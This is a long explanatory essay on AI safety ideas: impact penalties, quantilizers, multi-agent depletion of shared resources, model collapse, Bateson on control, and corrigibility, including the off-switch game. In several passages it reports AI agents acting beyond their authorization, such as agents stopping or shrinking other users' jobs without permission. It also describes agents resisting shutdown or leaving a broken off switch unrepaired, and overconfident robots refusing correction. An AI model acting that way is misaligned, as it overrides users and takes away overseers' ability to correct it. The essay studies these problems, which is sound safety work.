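Suppose an acrobat trained with an impact penalty starts to tip, and will fall unless it moves its arms to restore its balance. Each of three auxiliary goals has an attainable value of 1 on the wire and 0 after a fall. Leaving out the denominator for now, moving the arms changes each value by 1 compared with inaction, so the penalty is 3. If staying up earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' usual setting, moving the arms scores about 1 − 2 = −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the acrobat does nothing and falls.

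Including the denominator makes the problem worse. It is the sum of the values attainable after a fall, which are all zero, so the penalty is undefined. If a fall leaves each value at 0.01, the penalty is 99. Turner and colleagues allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids undefined or very large penalties but still penalizes the acrobat for staying up.

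A penalty that counts only decreases is 0 when the acrobat regains balance, so that action scores 1 against 0 for falling, and the acrobat survives. But the penalty would also be 0 if the acrobat stayed up by throwing the balancing pole into the audience, since no auxiliary goal would be harder to achieve than after a fall. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty ignores coffee spilled on the seats.

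The designer also can't penalize only decreases in cases like the acrobat's and absolute changes in all others. A robot that disables its off switch and an acrobat who prevents a fall both raise every auxiliary value from 0 to 1 compared with doing nothing, so any penalty computed from those values alone treats them alike. Penalizing absolute changes keeps the robot from disabling its switch, but it also keeps the acrobat from preventing the fall. Penalizing only decreases allows both. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing that people want the shutdown and don't want the fall.

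*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identifies the general problem that inaction is not a safe baseline for a task that needs continuous control. It suggests that experts could design a safe default policy, but this takes time and is not always possible. For the acrobat, "keep balancing in the usual way" would be enough. The impact measure would then penalize hurling the pole, as a change from that default, but not ordinary arm movements.

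A baseline can also become unsafe after the agent starts work. In the earlier model of dependence, a hospital that loses its AI system falls to its normal level in the first week, but to 10 below normal once it has fully adapted. Suppose an action by the AI leaves the hospital at 6 below normal. In the first week, a penalty on decreases relative to inaction is 6. Three years later the penalty is zero, because inaction would leave the hospital at 10 below normal, which is worse. The system can therefore do more harm without penalty as the hospital comes to depend on it.

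Lindner and colleagues describe three further problems with impact measures. First, the stepwise baseline prevents good offsetting as well as bad. If a robot leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, and the wind would then knock over a vase, the robot is penalised when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Second, where tiny actions have large and unpredictable effects, everything the robot does looks like a big change, so it does nothing. Third, a penalty on the weight of a factory's waste may favour releasing a little poison over releasing a lot of oxygen.

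### Impact penalties for newer systems

Choosing λ is also hard. If it is too low, the agent does damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, and penalize an action by how far those scores differ from the scores for a cautious default. After each step,

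λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(lossₜ − α),

where the loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm people will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the chosen targets, and weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave.

This is a governor for caution, and it works only if more caution means less harm, a condition Overman and Bayati state explicitly. If the acrobat's default were to do nothing, each fall would raise λ, and a higher λ would make the next fall more likely. The loop would then amplify errors instead of correcting them, like the thermostat with its heater wired backwards.

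*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's goals instead of weighing them against each other. A penalty on changes to auxiliary goals ranks above the agent's ordinary task, so no amount of success at the task can offset the penalty. This makes the choice of comparison for measuring those changes more important, because no reward could outweigh a penalty on the wrong thing.

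Language-model agents cause side effects of the kind these penalties target. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models did something the user had not authorized in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the trap was an ambiguous request, against an average of 8.4 per cent for other traps. It was about twice as high for tasks with interdependent items or several tools as for tasks with independent items, which fits Bateson's view that trouble comes from links people overlook. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for tasks that are completed but cause harm, and warns that completion may reassure users and lead them to miss the damage.

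When a request doesn't make clear which of two contacts the user means, the agent should ask. A penalty is not the right fix here, because measuring the agent's impact more precisely won't tell it whom to email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of mistakes, and none of its variants learned to ask in such cases.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that worked for different teams and could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing that harm cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in situations designed as traps. The penalty made the agents more careful about how they helped, but the rate at which they granted favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

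### What flexibility would add

The first question Bateson's idea raises is whose flexibility counts. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent can still do. If a robot changes the lock on a shared workshop and keeps the only key, it can still enter and use every tool, so its penalty may be close to zero even though everyone else has lost access. Measuring the agent's own abilities makes sense if the aim is to redirect it later, but they are a poor proxy for other people's abilities. The penalty for harming an absent team is an improvement, though it worked because the designers already knew which team to protect. Other measures, including some based on empowerment, go further by measuring the choices available to other people.

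The acrobat also shows that some variables should move so that others can stay still. The standard penalty gives every auxiliary goal the same weight. If most of those goals concern where the arms are, the agent will hold its arms still and fall. The general formula allows different weights, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning them from human feedback. Bateson's advice amounts to giving high weights to the few things that must last and low weights to the things that sustain them, but he gave no method for telling the two apart.

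The most useful thing flexibility adds to impact measures may be the distance to a limit. Suppose a variable can safely range from 0 to 10. Moving it from 5 to 7 leaves a margin of 3, while moving it from 8 to 10 leaves none. If the agent can undo either move, undiscounted relative reachability assigns no penalty to either, even though the next small disturbance after the second move does harm. An agent with a complete model of possible disturbances would account for this, because some states would become less likely to be reachable. Flexibility therefore adds nothing in principle to an ideal impact measure, but it could help an agent that knows the limits and not what is going to happen, which is more common.

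Flexibility is harder to measure in a city or a forest, because people rarely know the limits before crossing them. Ecologists look for growing fluctuations as a sign that a threshold is near, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that a manager who suppresses fluctuations also suppresses the warning. Flexibility is easier to measure in Bateson's telephone exchange. In the simplest model, with a single line and callers who wait their turn, the average time from joining the queue to hanging up is 1/(1 − u) times the average length of a call, where u is the share of time the line is busy. That average time is twice the average call length when the line is busy 50 per cent of the time, ten times at 90 per cent, and a hundred times at 99 per cent.

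Computer systems are closer to the telephone exchange than to the forest. Suppose an agent finishes its task but leaves temporary files that fill a shared disk to 99 per cent. The agent can delete them at any time, so a measure of irreversible change does not count them, but the next program to save a file may crash. Administrators already set alarms for full disks and call the spare space headroom. An overseer could penalise the agent for reducing the headroom available to everyone who shares the system, and test whether this prevents failures that existing impact measures miss.

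## Maximizing one quantity and depleting shared resources

Bateson thought that the surest way to lose flexibility was to maximize a single variable. In his 1970 paper for New York's planners, he wrote that species and civilizations reach dead ends when they take a course that helps in the short run, build it into their habits, and find out much later that it is ruinous. He called this pattern "more surely lethal" when people choose their actions to maximize single variables. He offered no evidence for that comparison, but he returned to the idea in *Mind and Nature* (1979).

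### Is more of anything always better?

In his later book, *Mind and Nature*, Bateson argued that biology has no "monotone" values. Everything an organism wants has a best amount, above which it becomes toxic. Too little or too much calcium, for example, is harmful. He applied the rule to oxygen, psychotherapy and conflict in a relationship, since a relationship without any conflict is dull. Money was his exception, because people always prefer $1,001 to $1,000. He called the philosophy behind that preference antibiological, and suspected that too much money might also become toxic to its owners.

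In a fable that follows, a geneticist, Dr Posif, breeds a cart horse with twice the normal length, height and thickness. It weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones have only four times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone carries double the load and the horse cannot stand. It also overheats, so its keepers hose it down all day. If it produces eight times the heat, and its skin has four times the area and twice the thickness, the difference between its body temperature and that of its surroundings has to be four times as large for it to lose that heat.

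The horse shows why an animal has a best size. Weight, strength and cooling change at different rates as an animal grows, so at some point it can no longer support or cool itself. The best size depends on the rest of the design. A bull elephant weighs about as much as Posif's horse and stands easily, because its legs are much thicker.

Bateson's rule holds for most of what a body takes in. It doesn't hold for natural selection, which favors inherited traits that leave more surviving descendants, however many there already are. The rule also doesn't show that maximizing is harmful in itself. Maximizing calcium intake is harmful, but someone who maximized their health would take the right amount of calcium.

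### No upper limit, or something left out

Bateson's argument conflates two faults an objective can have, lacking an upper limit and leaving out something people value. In the earlier example, a situation is worth ln a + ln b, and there are ten units to divide between a and b. This objective has no upper limit, but an optimizer that maximizes it stops at five of each, which is the best result available.

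The missing limit matters when the optimizer can enlarge its budget. Going from 10 units to 20 adds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, to its objective, and so does going from 20 to 40, so the optimizer always gains by acquiring more. It will stop only if its objective also counts what other people lose and their losses exceed its gains.

The best argument for Bateson's preference for "enough" is that an upper limit makes an incomplete objective less dangerous. A robot rewarded only for *a* takes all ten units and leaves none of *b*. If its reward stops increasing at six units of *a*, it leaves four units of *b*, even though its objective doesn't include *b*.

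Maximizing is also fairly safe when the available actions have limited effects. A route planner can minimize travel time safely because it can only choose among roads, and a chess program can maximize its chance of winning safely because it can only move pieces. The safety depends on the situation as well as the objective. If the chess program could rent more computers, maximizing its chance of winning would favor renting as many as possible.

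### One owner and many

Suppose a lake can hold K tonnes of fish and a small population grows at a rate r. With N tonnes in the water and a catch of H tonnes a year,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H.

The largest catch that can continue forever is rK/4, with half of K left in the water. For K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4 per year, that is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500. An owner who maximizes the long-run catch will therefore protect those 500 tonnes. Maximizing one quantity does not always deplete what it depends on.

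Impatience can make it true. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner who maximizes profit may do best by exterminating the stock. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many are left, and money in the bank earns interest at a rate δ, the most profitable stock to keep is

N* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

At 5 per cent interest, the owner of the lake keeps about 440 tonnes. Large whales multiply by only a few per cent a year, so at 10 per cent interest, according to the formula, an owner would make the most money by killing them all and banking the proceeds. In practice, the last whales are expensive to find, which gives them some protection.

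Ignorance can also lead a single owner to ruin a resource. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the political scientist James Scott's history of German scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters replaced mixed woods with evenly spaced timber trees and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But without leaf litter and varied plants, the soil deteriorated, and storms and disease did more damage. These harms took several generations to become visible, so even a patient forester could have made the mistake.

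Competing users can deplete a shared resource even when they are patient and know how it regrows. Suppose that fish left in a lake double by next month, when n boats will share whatever is there equally. A crew that leaves a tonne in the water gets 2/n tonnes back. If there is only one boat, its crew gets two tonnes by waiting. With five boats, each crew gets back only 0.4 tonnes, so it does better to take the tonne now. Each of the five crews has the same goal as the single crew, to maximize its own total catch. Dividing the catch into fixed shares will help, but giving each crew a longer time horizon won't.

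Bateson's 1968 position paper lists trusts, companies, political parties, unions and nations as "self-maximizing entities" with a legal status something like that of persons. He never said what a union or a nation maximizes. For companies, the obvious candidate is profit, which has no upper limit. But whether profit-seeking depletes a resource depends partly on who else has access to it. After the Second World War, an international commission limited the total number of whales that fleets could kill in the Antarctic each season. For years it did not divide that total among the fleets, so they raced one another to catch the whales first. The whales also bred too slowly to be worth saving as an investment, so even a single fleet maximizing profit would have had a reason to deplete them.

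### Limits, "good enough" and quantilizers

If maximizing is risky, a designer can instead give a machine a range to stay within, as with a thermostat. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a more general rule, satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) recommend satisficing for software that governments use. Their example is a system to reduce pretrial imprisonment, which its designers compared with the court service's existing rule rather than a theoretical best. The system led to fewer people in custody and a fairer selection of who was held. De Unánue and Sobrino find the same idea in Ashby's homeostat, a machine designed to stay within workable limits rather than find an optimum.

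A limit on the outcome doesn't limit the plan, however. Suppose an AI system has to make 100 paperclips. Buying wire and bending it would be good enough, but so would seizing a steelworks, and the goal gives no reason to prefer either plan. If the system tries to be as certain as possible of reaching 100, it becomes a maximizer again. Its confidence never quite reaches 100 per cent, so it can always make success slightly more likely by recounting the paperclips, guarding the factory or preventing its own shutdown.

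Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy that people trust, such as the range of actions human traders take. It ranks those actions by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q.

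This gives a guarantee about harm that nobody has measured. Let P(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and c(a) the cost of that action, which is never negative. Choosing from the top fraction q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a),

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. A 10 per cent quantilizer therefore incurs at most ten times the base policy's expected cost. If human traders choose a plan that crashes the market once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The worst case occurs when every dangerous plan is in the top tenth. As q approaches zero, the machine approaches a maximizer and the guarantee disappears.

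The bound is correct, but its usefulness depends on the base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance, but it also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

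Repeated choices weaken the guarantee quickly. If a machine quantilizes each of five successive actions at 10 per cent, a harmful sequence can become 10⁵ times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions keeps the factor at ten, but then people have to trust a distribution over plans.

Quantilizing also helps only with certain errors in the proxy. The abstract of Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) reports that quantilizing has a better guarantee than plain imitation or optimization if the human examples are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, either imitation or optimization does better.

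A quantilizer might also resist shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to produce any of ten outcomes, and nine of them require the machine to stay on. A 10 per cent quantilizer would choose the top-ranked outcome, which requires the machine to stay on in nine-tenths of possible rankings. This result depends on the outcomes being equally likely. If the base policy instead imitates people who resist correction once in a thousand times, the bound limits a 10 per cent quantilizer to resisting once in a hundred.

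Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter. The discussion contrasts this with giving an AI diminishing returns, which is compatible with ordinary maximization of expected value. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* argues for designs with no utility function at all, a more radical change, since quantilizers still rank actions by one.

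### Language models with bounded goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect limits when the instructions contain them. Each test lasted 100 steps, and the model could see its instructions, its past actions and their rewards. In one task, it had to keep two independent levels near a target of 100 by choosing how much to add to each. It earned one point per unit added. Whenever a level was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten times that distance in points, so it lost 110 points for a level 11 units away. The model couldn't reduce a level, so after an overshoot it had to wait for random changes to bring the level down.

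With a single level, both models mostly succeeded. With two, they often began well but then kept adding to one level long after it had passed its limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps but finished with one level 227 units above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step. By then that level was 10,984 units above its target, so the model earned 325 points for adding and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

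A third task rewarded two growing totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on giving all ten units per step to the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. Before the penalty, this earned about 254 points, while an even split of the same units would have earned about 337. Results improved with an explicit hint to balance the two totals, but some failures remained.

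These models were not maximizing the rewards they were given, since their actions lost them a great deal of reward. The experiments provide little evidence about the dangers of maximizing a well-defined quantity, but they show that a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest one possible explanation, that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions, so a few increases lead to more. They did not test this against their other explanations.

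The evidence is also limited, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times with each of two small models from 2024, published selected extracts, and gave no overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models which go wrong in this way usually don't recover. The rules partly explain this in the task with two levels, because a model that started choosing sensibly again at 200 units above the target could only wait.

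### Language models sharing a resource

*BioBlue* also includes a renewable stock. The stock can hold 20 units, and harvesting five at each step keeps it full. GPT-4o mini let it fill up and then took only two, three or four units at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. Competition can't explain this, because each stock had only one user. The model couldn't have destroyed the stock, because at least one unit always grew back.

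In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, several agents compete for a shared resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that maximum, so together they can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tonnes, it collapses. Of the 15 models tested, all but the most capable failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it for a full year in less than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when their prompts stated what would happen if everyone took the same amount. This reminder left the incentive to overfish unchanged, so some of the depletion came from a failure to foresee the agents' joint effect.

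Newer models can also waste a shared resource without fighting over it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave four to sixteen researchers a shared overnight AI computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent served all the researchers, or each had their own. The scores are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
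|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Many of the separate agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did. The budget did not regrow, so this was a failure to divide a fixed resource, not the depletion of a renewable one.

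Comparing one agent with many is a good way to separate the two causes of depletion, but the coordinator also had more information because it saw every request. Paliskara and colleagues got better results by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In another test, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, firmer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. These gains suggest that much of the loss came from nobody taking responsibility, which is easier to fix than a conflict of interest.

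Agents can also leave a resource idle because they all respond to the same news. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. After they learned that the larger service was working again, each had a good reason to choose it. When all nine did, they completed six jobs and the other service went unused. If each agent had chosen the larger service at random 81 per cent of the time, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

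One could test Bateson's claim directly by giving GovSim's lake to one agent and then to five copies of it, with the same information in both cases. If the single agent emptied the lake, its objective or its reasoning would be at fault. If only the group emptied it, better objectives for each agent would not be enough, and the group would need a rule for sharing.

### Public answers after ChatGPT

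AI developers rely on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. They trained their models on its archive, and programmers now ask those models instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The average quality of posts did not change noticeably, so ChatGPT was not replacing only the bad questions.

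The fall has continued, from about 108,000 questions in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Not all of this is due to AI. The monthly number had already dropped by almost half from its 2014 peak before ChatGPT's release, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly.

This case resembles the five boats more than the impatient owner, because a programmer who asks a chatbot gets a fast private answer, while the loss of one public answer is spread over everyone who might have read it. The archive can stop growing even if no AI system pursues a harmful objective.

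Coding models have so far kept improving despite the loss. Their developers can learn from users' conversations, pay experts, and check whether a program runs, and Stack Overflow has sold them access to its archive. The companies that helped cause the site's decline may therefore be the ones best able to manage without it. But the supply of new answers that anyone can read has shrunk, which hurts people without a paid model and small developers without millions of users.

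### Models trained on their own output

As people write less in public, machines produce a larger share of public writing. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that the coding tool Claude Code will write over 20 per cent of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that training on such material could ruin later models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare patterns disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

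A simple calculation shows how variety disappears. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by the standard method of maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that curve, and keep repeating this, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each time, because a sample usually misses some of the extremes. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original.

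Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their old data. They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation learns from the last. If new synthetic data replaces the old, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If it is added to the old, the nth batch is only one of n, and its contribution to the error falls to 1/n². The total therefore never exceeds

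1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. Their experiments with language models and image generators also found that keeping the earlier data prevented collapse.

Later work narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also for regression, that adding more data may eventually stop improving a model if even one example in a thousand is synthetic. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because error can stay within a limit without falling. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that checking synthetic data and discarding the bad examples can prevent the damage. Checking is easier for code, which can be tested, than for history or medical advice.

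Schmer-Galunder compares model collapse with the German forests. The comparison works for developers who replace their old data, as the foresters replaced their old woods, but a developer that keeps its archive is better off than the foresters were. Even so, an archive goes out of date, and one that ends in 2022 won't contain programmers' answers about software released in 2026.

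## Two-way control and corrigibility

AI models learn from what people write in public, and people write less in public once they can ask the models instead. Bateson thought influence always runs in both directions like this, so nobody can control a system from one side. In London he gave the example of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who thought he could control German public opinion with a vast communication system. But Goebbels needed spies to tell him what people were saying about his propaganda, and he had to adjust it to their reports. Bateson concluded that such a controller "cannot have a simple lineal control", and that in general "the part can never control the whole".

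Bateson makes the same point about the steam engine in his 1971 essay on alcoholism. The engine's governor responds partly to the effects of its own earlier movements, so he called "governor" a misnomer if it implies that this part has one-sided control over the rest. He presented this as something already known about every system of this kind, not as a hypothesis to test.

### What "two-way" could mean

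The claim that control is two-way could mean that each side influences the other, that both sides have equal influence, or that attempts at control fail. Bateson's examples support only the first meaning, mutual influence, but his conclusion is closer to the third, that attempts at control fail.

By definition, a controller that uses feedback both influences a system and is influenced by it. Influence runs only one way when a controller ignores its results, as a lawn sprinkler on a timer does when it runs in the rain. Responding to a system usually improves control, so the need to respond is not evidence that control is impossible.

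In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, Glanville argues for something like equal influence. He calls control in a thermostat "shared" and says that neither the switch nor the boiler is the controller. He also draws on the law of requisite variety, which in his version requires a controller to have at least as many states as the system it controls. He reasons that if each side controls the other, both must have the same number of states.

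The thermostat is a counterexample to the claim that a controller needs as many states as the system it controls. Its switch has two positions, while the room can be at any temperature. Two positions are enough because people only need the temperature to stay within a degree or so, and because the switch acts repeatedly. Ten successive on-or-off decisions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, heating patterns. The room and the dial also influence each other unequally, because the room can move the dial only through a person who feels cold and decides to turn it.

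The governor refutes the claim that control fails, since it keeps the engine's speed steady by responding to it. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when a controller that touches only part of a system can steer all of it. Suppose two rooms share a wall and only one has a heating and cooling unit. Let x be the temperature of that room and y the temperature of the other, both measured relative to outdoors, and let u be the unit's output:

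dx/dt = −2x + y + u, dy/dt = x − 2y.

Kalman's test traces where the control acts directly, where its effects go next, and so on. For a system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with n variables, the controller can reach any state if the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B point in n independent directions. Here the columns are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), so the unit can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures, but it cannot hold them at every pair. The second room stays steady only when x = 2y, so the unit can keep the rooms at 20 and 10 degrees above outdoors, but not both at 15.

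Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási extended this test to large networks in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They found that a controller could steer some social networks through a small share of their members, but would have to act independently on about 80 per cent of the nodes in gene regulatory networks. Noah Cowan and colleagues replied in 2012 that if each variable also tends to return to normal by itself, as many do, a single control signal is generally enough, though it may have to reach several nodes. All these results assume a linear system, a correct map of it and no limit on how hard the controller can push. They still refute the claim that a part can never steer the whole, though a part can't hold every variable wherever it likes.

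Public opinion is harder to map than two rooms, and the evidence on Nazi radio fits neither Goebbels's view nor Bateson's. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with better and worse reception. After the Nazis took over broadcasting in 1933, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. It was most effective where antisemitism had long been common and backfired where it had been rare. Goebbels had a great deal of influence, but the effect of his broadcasts depended on listeners' existing attitudes.

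Some social theorists still deny that outsiders can control a social system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system and should instead learn how it works and shape its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to control as they define it, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep.

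### Eight disturbances, two responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a firmer limit on control. Suppose that eight different disturbances can strike a system, that a regulator has two possible responses, and that if the regulator always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. The regulator must meet at least four of the disturbances with the same response, so at least four outcomes remain possible. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Measured in bits, the regulator in this example can remove at most one of three bits of variety, which leaves at least two.

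The proof fails if a single response can absorb several disturbances, as an umbrella keeps off both drizzle and steady rain. An off switch is an extreme case, because switching an AI system off in time has the same result however the system misbehaves. The law therefore doesn't show that people need as many responses as an AI system has behaviours.

They do need to know when to press the switch. Ashby also stated his law in terms of information, saying that a regulator can't remove more uncertainty than it receives information about. If four of a system's eight behaviours are dangerous, its overseer needs only one bit of information, "safe" or "dangerous", but that bit has to be right. An overseer who relies on the system's reports gets that information from the system she is supposed to control.

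Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of four conditions for being in control. The others are being able to set and change goals, having a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and keeping the goals of subordinate systems aligned with one's own. They distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it uses, since a powerful heater is of little use if someone has capped its output. People can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI can reduce their variety by eroding their skills and can also increase the variety they have to deal with. For example, faking evidence has become easy, while courts still need a lot of time to check it.

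The framework also identifies a trade-off that matters for oversight. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion can cope with more kinds of trouble, but the drivers also get more room to depart from its goals. However, "variety" in this framework comes to cover power, speed, reach and willingness to act, which nobody can count together. Ashby's arithmetic therefore no longer applies, though the framework is still a useful checklist of ways to lose control.

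### What a good regulator has to know

Chin and colleagues also say that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, and cite a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. The paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were proved, it would matter a lot for AI, because people can't fully model the systems they oversee.

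*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that the theorem proves much less. A system is in some random state S, the regulator sees S perfectly and chooses a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes Z as predictable as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness. They prove that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

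Suppose a house is at 20 degrees on cold days and 25 on mild days with the heating on, and at 12 and 20 with it off. The best regulator heats only on cold days, which keeps the house at 20. If it tossed a coin on mild days, the temperature would vary. You can tell the weather from what this regulator does, so in a weak sense it models the weather. But if the owner installs a machine that gives 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator runs it every day. This regulator also satisfies the theorem, even though you can't tell the weather from what it does.

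*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the claim about models misleading. Under the theorem, a regulator is good if its outcomes are predictable, whether or not they are desirable, so one that reliably heated a house to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would qualify. A reader commenting on the piece adds that a household thermostat doesn't fit the theorem's set-up, because it senses the temperature of the room and not the weather that disturbs it. The theorem is no evidence that overseers must understand an AI system to control it, though they may well need to.

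### From a shutdown button to the off-switch game

Nate Soares and colleagues gave corrigibility its standard definition in 2015. In Thorstad's restatement (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

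Soares and colleagues then narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* lists their requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent or cause the press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. This list no longer covers manipulation, except where it affects the button.

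One early idea was to compensate the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points if it carries on and 1 if it shuts down, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. A bonus of 12 for shutting down would give it a reason to press its shutdown button itself. A bonus of exactly 9 makes it indifferent. But an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain the button, and if repairing a broken one would lose it 0.1 points, it will leave the button broken.

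*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent an incentive to keep its off switch. The agent is a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

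0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If she always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by waiting because her decision tells it something it didn't know. If she instead makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only when e is below 0.4.

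That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better when e < 1 − p. A robot that is 95 per cent sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also deny the switch to a competent adult.

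*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer has to strike between a robot so certain that it may override a fallible person and one so uncertain that it defers too much to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a person of limited rationality will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

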